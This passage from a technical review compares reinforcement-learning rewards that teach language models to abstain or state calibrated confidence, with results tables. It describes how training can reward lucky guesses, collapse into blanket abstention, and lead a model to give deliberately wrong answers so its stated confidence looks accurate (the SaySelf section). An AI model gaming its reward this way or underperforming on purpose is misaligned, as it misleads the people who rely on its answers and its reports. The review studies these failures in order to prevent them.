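| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 12.6 | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% | −26.0 |
| Fixed 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 23.4 | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% | 6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.0 | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% | 2.1 |

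KARL kept more right answers than the fixed reward on both models, but it also produced more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank it first on their own composite measure. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, KARL scores slightly better for Llama and somewhat worse for Qwen. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as many, the fixed reward scores better for both.

KARL is also a poor fit for multiple-choice questions, because one lucky guess makes the whole group count as solvable. In the group with one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions, the lucky guess would get an advantage of 2.65, while the abstentions and wrong guesses would each get −0.38. With four options and eight blind guesses, at least one guess is correct 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues trained on open questions, where blind guesses rarely succeed.

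The first stage can't use the right-or-wrong reward for every question. When Gao and colleagues tried that, the model stopped abstaining and didn't resume in the second stage, for the same reason that Granite never learned to abstain in mathematics. Using the right-or-wrong reward for 25% or 75% of the questions worked nearly as well as using it for half, according to their composite measure.

A gentler correction adjusts only the abstentions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rewards 1, 0 and −1 and standardises them as usual. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. GRPO's standardisation can't cancel this adjustment because it has already been applied. In the group with one lucky guess, p̂ is 1/4, so the advantage of each abstention rises from 0.38 to 0.88, while that of the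 lucky guess stays at 1.89. If three of the four attempts had been right, the advantage of each abstention would have fallen by 0.5.

The measured benefit of TIAR is small. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should, using 20 datasets divided into 31 subsets. TIAR had a better abstention score than the fixed reward on 17 of the subsets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well by chance 36% of the time, and each method had only one run. The adjustment also favours abstention most when every attempt fails, the situation to which Gao and colleagues attribute collapse. Training lasted only 20 steps, probably too few to show whether TIAR makes collapse more likely.

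### Predicting which way training will go

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, try to predict such collapses from the rewards. They study setups in which the model chooses between a response that is always rewarded and an attempt that is rewarded only if a checker accepts it. Adding L to every reward puts abstention in this form. "I don't know" then always earns L, a right answer earns 1 + L, and a wrong one earns nothing. With centred advantages, training on a group that contains both kinds of response reinforces attempts when p(1 + L) is greater than L. This is the same confidence threshold as before, except that p is now the model's average success rate before training.

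They tested the prediction on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which correctly answered 70.1% of the grade-school mathematics problems it attempted. The critical penalty should therefore be 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every problem. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, even though the corresponding threshold of 75% was above its initial accuracy.

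Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that abstentions crowd out attempts, but the remaining attempts get better with practice, and answering recovers if the success rate passes the threshold in time. They had no control for the mathematics run, but they had one for a set of logic puzzles. In the puzzles, claiming without proof that a statement follows from the given rules always earns a reward, so a collapsed model does this instead of abstaining. They compared two ways of rewarding attempts. One rewarded attempts that the checker accepted. The other rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving at the puzzles could not increase the reward. With rewards 5% short of the threshold, the model recovered in all four runs with the checker and collapsed in all four with random rewards.

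The race suggests changing the reward during training. On the puzzles, a model first trained with a large reward for valid attempts stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was reduced. A model given the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it once accuracy has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this on abstention, and the experience with KARL suggests that the small penalty could eliminate abstention altogether, leaving nothing for a larger penalty to reinforce later.

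### Putting the threshold in the question

A fixed penalty produces a model for one threshold, but someone who wants a quick opinion and someone who is about to prescribe a drug need different thresholds. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model for all thresholds with Explicit Risk Thresholding, which states a randomly chosen threshold t in each question and sets the penalty to t/(1 − t). The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold, which they attributed to the noise of training on many thresholds at once. Reinforced Hesitation, another method from 2025, uses a separate model for each penalty. Its paper argues that one model lacks the capacity to serve them all.

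He, He and colleagues found a simpler reason in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026). Explicit Risk Thresholding uses original GRPO, and most groups contain only one or two different rewards. The model learns nothing from a group with one reward, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the penalty, as it does in Gao and colleagues' groups of abstentions and mistakes. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions carry information about the target, and these were rare and became rarer during training.

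RLEC makes three changes. The first drops the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. Without that division, questions with high targets dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target t approaches 100%. The second change multiplies all rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is an adjustable number. A right answer then earns (1 − t)ᵇ, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹. Since this rescales all three rewards by the same factor, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

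Here is the effect on a group with four abstentions and four wrong answers. Each entry is the advantage of an abstention, and the advantage of a wrong answer is the negative of that entry.

| Target t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Original GRPO | Centred, b = 0 | Centred, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

Original GRPO pushes the model towards abstaining equally strongly at every target. With b = 0, the push is 81 times as strong at a target of 90% as at 10%, and with b = 1 it is 9 times as strong.

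The third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large differences at the start teach the model to distinguish the targets, and the smaller ones later keep training stable. When He and colleagues held b at 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b held at 0.5 it learned this late, and at 1 it hardly learned it at all. Restoring the division by the standard deviation also made the model insensitive to the target, which is the most direct evidence for their diagnosis.

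Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters were trained on 30,000 questions, half mathematical and half factual, with targets between 0 and 90%, and then tested on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a right-or-wrong reward, with TruthRL's fixed penalty or with Explicit Risk Thresholding barely changed. The training reduced ability only slightly. With a target of zero, which means the model should answer everything, average accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 47.1% after ordinary training.

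This shows that one model can learn to respond to a stated target, but it doesn't reliably meet it. At a target of 90%, average accuracy fell 9 points short. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, where accuracy averaged 38 points below the target. The smaller model could answer only about 5% of these questions. Averaged over all targets, refusing every question would have scored better on SimpleQA-Verified and on two of the other benchmarks.

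The model did much better on AIME problems. He and colleagues varied the target there in steps of one percentage point, up to 95%. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, and accuracy usually met or exceeded the target, even above the highest target used in training. Wrong answers also disappeared much faster than right ones as the target rose. The likely difference is that a model can notice when a derivation has gone wrong, whereas a false memory of a date may feel no different from a true one. (He and colleagues put it in terms of missing knowledge, which leaves fewer solvable questions to separate from the rest.)

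### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model can abstain often and still ignore the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. The prompts included the scoring rule from the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, under which a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. (Subtracting t from each mark gives He and colleagues' reward with b = 1.) In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rates.

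| Prompt | No rule stated | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had almost no effect. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were carefully following a strict rule.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%. Moon then made the task easier by telling the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

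Larger models do somewhat better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models four-option questions and let them abstain. The models ranged from 27 billion to several hundred billion parameters, except for GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed. Each model's confidence in its answer predicted whether it would abstain. In Gemma 3, the researchers also altered the internal activity that represents confidence. Raising confidence this way made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more. So these models have a usable confidence signal and use it to decide whether to answer.

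Models still don't apply a stated threshold accurately. According to Moon's account of the same study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and GPT-4o should never have abstained. Moon also reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

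Training on a few thresholds may not fix this. Moon used imitation learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" at the 75% threshold, both models answered over 90% of the questions. RLEC uses reinforcement learning and many more thresholds, so it may be less sensitive to wording, but a developer should test this before relying on it.

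### Judging whether the training worked

Accuracy on answered questions says little without coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. He and colleagues score a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, which gives these totals:

| Model | Answered | Right | Accuracy when answering | Score at t = 25% | Score at t = 75% |
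|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 80% | 44 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 95% | 28 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 1 |

Model C has perfect accuracy and the lowest score at both thresholds. Model A scores higher than Model B when the penalty for mistakes is small, but lower when it is large. A model that always abstains scores zero, so a model with a negative score would have done better by always abstaining.

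A developer should report results separately for each threshold, because an average across thresholds can hide the fact that a model ignores them. In He and colleagues' tests, the runs with b fixed at different values had broadly similar average scores, even though the run with b = 1 had hardly distinguished the targets during training. The developer should therefore ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that, as the threshold rises, coverage falls and no question switches from declined to answered.

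To check whether a model is declining questions it could answer, the developer can ask those questions again and require an answer. If the model is right on more than a share t of them, it is abstaining too much. Some right answers are expected, because blind guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, and a model with a threshold of 75% should decline questions it would get right 60% of the time. The overall share can also hide a group of questions that the model knew well. Moon's model with two training thresholds declined about 94% of the questions on which the original model's estimated chance of being right was above 75%.

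The results also depend on what counts as an abstention. Without Moon's extra line, the grading model classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these did not openly decline in their first sentence. In training, the definition of an abstention becomes part of the reward. A definition that includes vague replies lets the model avoid the penalty by being vague, while one that requires an exact phrase penalizes an honest abstention in other words as much as a mistake.

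## Scoring the model's stated confidence

A model that either answers or abstains needs a confidence threshold for deciding when to answer. A developer can instead train the model to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right, so that readers can choose their own threshold. This works only if the stated probabilities are well calibrated.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

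The usual 1-or-0 reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, but it can still push the stated number up. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question state 90% and are right 60% of the time, while the other half state 50% and are right 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so the expected advantage is +0.10 for responses stating 90% and −0.10 for those stating 50%. Training therefore makes "90%" more common, although that figure overstates the accuracy of the responses that give it by 30 points.

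In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and asked the model to state its confidence during testing. Their main measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, so zero means perfect calibration.

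Before training, the model answered 39.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%. Ordinary training raised accuracy to 63.0% and lowered the calibration error to 0.37, but a model that stated 100% confidence every time would have the same error, since 37% of the answers were still wrong. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again matches the share of wrong answers.

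Three later papers made similar measurements before proposing their own corrections: *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), and *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The table gives calibration errors before and after ordinary training.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Similar test questions | Other test questions |
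|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (DeepSeek-R1 version) | Mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
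| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics, science, logic | 0.45 → 0.29 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics, science, logic | 0.13 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.34 |

In most rows, calibration improved on questions like those in training, where accuracy rose, and worsened elsewhere. The small Llama model is the exception. Its stated confidence was initially fairly close to its accuracy of 37%, but after training its confidence averaged about 92% while its accuracy was 46%.

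*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities instead of stated numbers. On open questions, the researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Further training with GRPO lowered the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.135, a drop they attribute to higher accuracy. Imitation learning on the same data lowered it to 0.034.

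One explanation for why reinforcement learning causes overconfidence is that it maximises reward instead of matching frequencies in the data. A 1-or-0 reward for a "Yes" or "No" verdict on whether an answer is right would certainly have that effect. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, saying "Yes" every time earns the most reward on average, so the probability of "Yes" moves towards 100% and no longer estimates the chance that the answer is right. But a developer can avoid this within reinforcement learning by making the reward depend on the probability itself.

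### Probability scoring in exams

Test theorists worked on such rewards in the 1960s. In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed that examinees give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. In 1966 the psychologist Emir Shuford and two colleagues worked out which scoring rules let examinees maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities, now known as proper scoring rules. Glenn Brier had published one in 1950 for weather forecasts.

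In an exam version of Brier's rule, the examinee spreads 100% over the options. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). For the question about the pregnant woman, someone who knows nothing and says so by putting 25% on each antibiotic scores 0.25 whichever one is right, so luck no longer helps. Someone who has narrowed the choice to nitrofurantoin and ceftriaxone and puts 50% on each scores 0.50. Someone who picks an antibiotic at random and puts 100% on it scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, for an average of −0.50.

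Reporting four probabilities for every question is tedious. In 1994 University College London (UCL) introduced a simpler scheme, developed by the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin, in which students choose an answer and one of three levels of certainty. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for users of the online teaching platform, gives these marks:

| Certainty | Right | Wrong | Average mark if the chance of being right is p |
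|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 (middling) | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 (quite sure) | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

Level 2 has a higher average mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 is greater than p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher average mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 is greater than 4p − 2, which means p > 0.8. A student who wants the highest average mark therefore reveals which of three ranges their confidence falls in. Since level 1 has no penalty, the student never has a reason to leave a question blank. A lucky guess at level 1 earns one mark, a third of what a right answer at level 3 earns. A blind guess among four options at level 3 loses 3.75 marks on average.

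Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, reports that UCL had used the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. The chapter *Confidence Based Marking* says that the scheme makes exam scores more reliable and more valid as a measure of knowledge, because chance affects them less. Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, repeats the claim about reliability. The claim is plausible, especially for true/false questions, where half of all blind guesses succeed, but the evidence comes mostly from the scheme's inventor. The chapter also notes that students take to the scheme readily, but few teachers use it.

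### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues brought probability scoring to reasoning models with RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, answers, assesses its uncertainty, and states a probability q that the answer is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q².

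| Stated confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

The expected score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals its true probability p of being correct. Since p² rises with p, a model that states its confidence honestly does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

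The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, the model can get the maximum score of zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%, while an honest answer scores −p(1 − p) on average. A full point for correctness is just enough to remove this incentive. With only half a point, a deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average than an honest attempt whenever p was below 0.5.

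The score for confidence must also be bounded. The logarithmic score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. It is proper but can fall without limit. If it is added to the one point for correctness, a model that gives its best answer and honestly states a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% gets zero. The model would therefore get more reward by failing on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Multiplying the correctness term by five lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight eliminates the problem.

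RLCR reached almost the same accuracy as ordinary training on both HotpotQA and mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37 on HotpotQA, and 0.10 instead of 0.26 on mathematics. Other researchers have since compared the two rewards on their own models. In each cell of the table, ordinary training comes first and RLCR second.

| Study and model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions |
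|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 54.8% | 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 66.0% | 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% / 52.1% | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% / 65.3% | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.52 / 0.31 |
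| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% / 65.1% | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.19 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% / 43.3% | 0.46 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 0.13 |

Calibration improved in every comparison, though an error of 0.2 or 0.3 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Accuracy results were mixed. Most studies found a drop of one to three points, but Lee and Lee's Llama model lost more than seven, and Wang and colleagues found a small gain. The reward itself gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on hard questions. If a model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its chance of being right. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

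Damani and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the reward or from asking the model to think about its uncertainty, and found that most of it came from the reward. Giving the ordinarily trained model the same instructions lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the uncertainty analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its responses.

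Some of the remaining overconfidence can be detected without an answer key. If a model gives several different answers to the same question over repeated attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more on unfamiliar questions.

### What RLCR does to a lucky guess

The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2q. A hit stated at 25% therefore stands only a quarter as far above a miss as a hit stated at 100% does. Here is the effect on the question about the pregnant woman, assuming that each random pick honestly states 25%:

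| Rollout | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage, Dr. GRPO | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sound reasoning, right | 90% | 0.99 | +0.94 | +1.45 |
| 2: random pick, right | 25% | 0.44 | +0.39 | +0.60 |
| 3: recall with an invented derivation, right | 90% | 0.99 | +0.94 | +1.45 |
| 4 and 5: random picks, wrong | 25% | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| 6 to 8: mistaken for a kidney infection, wrong | 80% | −0.64 | −0.69 | −1.06 |

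Under the 1-or-0 reward, all three right answers had the same advantage. When the reward also scores confidence, the lucky guess gets about 40% of the sound response's advantage. The recalled answer keeps full credit, because high confidence is justified when a model reliably remembers "nitrofurantoin", however bad the derivation.

The discount depends on the model stating its confidence honestly. If rollout 2 had stated 90%, it would have earned 0.99 like the others, and nothing in the lucky guess would have revealed the exaggeration. Training discourages exaggeration by penalizing confident wrong answers, so a blind guess stated at 100% earns −0.5 on average.

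Original GRPO can also cancel the discount, which works there only when stated confidence varies within the group. If all eight rollouts guess and state 25%, the group contains only two different rewards, so a single correct guess gets the usual advantage of 2.65. Under Dr. GRPO it gets 0.44, half of what it would get from a 1-or-0 reward.

RLCR still rewards guessing more than working through a question when working succeeds less often. In the earlier case, where working succeeds 15% of the time and guessing 25%, a model that states these probabilities as its confidence receives an average reward of 0.0225 for working and 0.0625 for guessing, a smaller gap than under the ordinary reward. If the model states 80% confidence whenever it has worked through the question, the average reward for working falls to −0.40 and the gap becomes much larger. RLCR could therefore favour guessing more than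 the ordinary reward does early in training, before the model has learned to state lower confidence when its reasoning is mistaken.

### How standardisation distorts confidence

Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether an experiment will succeed. The model states a probability, and the reward is the logarithmic score for the observed outcome. (A deliberately wrong answer isn't possible here, because the probability is the answer.)

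In their simplest test, each question belonged to one of 20 categories with its own true probability, and a minimal model chose a number from 1% to 99%. Under GRPO, the model learned to output 99% whenever the true probability was above one half and 1% whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two algorithms that don't use this division, also produced well-calibrated models. Accuracy was nearly the same in every case.

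This happens because all rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the rollouts state probabilities q close to 0.8. If the event happens, their scores differ little, because ln q changes slowly near q = 0.8. If it doesn't happen, the scores differ four times as much, because ln(1 − q) changes faster. These larger differences should restrain overconfidence. Standardisation rescales both sets of differences to the same size, so cases where the event doesn't happen count for a quarter of what they should.

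Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give a formula for the resulting bias. In large groups, training aims at a distorted probability proportional to

(true probability of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the scores under that outcome)

In the example, the weights are 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, so they push the model that correctly states 80% towards 94%. Once it states 94%, the same calculation gives 98%, and so on to the top of the scale. The squared error used in RLCR gives the same numbers.

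Ye and colleagues point out that the distortion can also make predictions too moderate. With more than two outcomes, or with widely scattered predictions, the more likely outcome may have the larger spread of scores. If its spread were twice as large, a true probability of 80% would become a target of 67%. But when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast news events, the division made predictions too extreme, as Bereket and Leskovec had found. It worsened the forecasts under both the squared and the logarithmic score, but had little effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred.

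These results count against Xie and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning inherently causes overconfidence, because the same kind of training gave good calibration once the reward was proper and was no longer divided by the standard deviation. For RLCR, the bias should be strongest on questions where all rollouts give the same answer, so they are all right or all wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, both outcomes affect the same standard deviation, so there is less distortion.

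### Averaging over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Explicit Risk Thresholding, the previous section's method of stating a confidence threshold in each question, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. When their model did not follow the thresholds, they had it output a confidence q instead and applied the thresholds afterwards. For a threshold t, the model counts as answering if q is at least t and as abstaining otherwise. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1.

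They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 for every threshold up to q and 2t − 1 for every threshold above it, which averages to 2q − q². A wrong answer averages to −q². These are exactly the rewards of RLCR, so RLCR already trains a model for all thresholds at once. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a score close to the logarithmic score, with a cut-off that keeps it bounded.

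Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On AIME 2024, their training gave a smoothed calibration error of 0.032 and an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 0.223 and 70.5% after ordinary training. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the error was 0.177 instead of 0.560. They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and described its calibration as on par with leading models of 2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.459, so its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

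A confidence estimate can also come from a separate part of the system. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and Wu and colleagues used its final prediction as the confidence. Its error was 0.061 on BeyondAIME but 0.665 on SimpleQA. Results also varied for Damani and colleagues, whose separate classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and did somewhat worse elsewhere.

### Confidence in the reasoning

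In Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, the model states its confidence in its reasoning (r) as well as in its answer (a). The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty proportional to (a − r)² if the answer is right and to r² if it is wrong. A model that picked an answer at random and stated 90% confidence in it but 25% in its reasoning would lose part of its reward if the guess were right.

Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama-8B. It also recovered most of the accuracy on mathematics that the Llama model had lost under RLCR, bringing it to 56.7%.

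However, the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound, and a model can avoid the first penalty by stating 90% confidence in both the answer and the reasoning. The reward also encourages the model to understate its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the numbers of an overconfident model. Lee and Lee's comparison is consistent with this. The penalty on wrong answers alone gave an error of 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone gave 0.21, about the same as RLCR. According to a language model used as a judge, confidence in the reasoning had come to match its quality better, but Lee and Lee acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

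### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Yang and colleagues worried that models might deliberately give wrong answers to make their confidence look accurate. They tested SaySelf, an earlier method whose reward in their comparison depends only on the squared error. SaySelf lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 37.2% to 13.1% on questions like those in training, while the model's calibration error fell to 0.06. The calculation for a reward without a correctness term predicts this result.

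C3RL adds two terms to the 1-or-0 reward. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10. It gains a bonus β if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and loses β otherwise. It also gains α for a right answer to a question that the untrained model failed ten times out of ten, and loses α for a wrong answer to a question that the untrained model always got right. The model has no incentive to fail on purpose as long as β is less than 0.5. However, the α term gives a lucky guess on a very hard question more credit than the 1-or-0 reward alone would.

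The evidence on C3RL conflicts. In Yang and colleagues' tests on three text benchmarks, C3RL had an average calibration error of 0.107 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.163 for RLCR, at about the same accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was more accurate than RLCR but less well calibrated. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and found that C3RL had a calibration error of 0.28 on mathematics and 0.48 elsewhere, far worse than RLCR and only slightly better than ordinary training.

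Yang and colleagues say that models learn finer distinctions in confidence with C3RL than with RLCR, which in their runs tended to produce only the lowest and highest confidence. But C3RL gives the same bonus for a stated confidence of 6 as for 10, so it trains the model only to judge whether an answer is more likely right than wrong. If stated confidence is above 5 in every rollout in a group, the bonus adds β to the reward for each right answer and subtracts β from the reward for each wrong one. The group then has only two reward values, so the standardised advantages are the same as in ordinary training. That could explain the poor result on Qwen3-8B, which almost never states low confidence at the start of training.

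### Models that rarely state low confidence

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model produces, and the average update to each number is proportional to how often the model states it. If 5% of responses state a confidence below 50%, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses contain none of them.

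After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still stated mostly high confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Even so, across the mathematics benchmarks, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 72% before training to 82% after.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation learning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response receives a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If three-eighths of the answers are right, the target is 69% for right answers and 19% for wrong ones. The researchers choose equal numbers of responses for each target, because otherwise most targets would be exactly 0 or 100%. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all of these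 responses, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

| Method on Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics: without / with CalibSFT | Calibration error, other questions: without / with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.31 / 0.18 |
| C3RL | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.17 |

CalibSFT also improved calibration for the other three methods tested, without lowering average accuracy. C3RL improved the most of the five, as one would expect if its reward had previously been applied to too few low-confidence responses.

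On multiple-choice questions, this preparation could reinforce lucky guesses. If a model guesses blindly among four options, the target confidence is 62.5% for a correct guess and 12.5% for a wrong one. Weighted by how often each occurs, these targets average 25%, but choosing equal numbers of each would teach the model to state about 37.5%. The model would also learn to imitate the reasoning behind lucky guesses, because their answers are right. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, where blind guesses rarely succeed.

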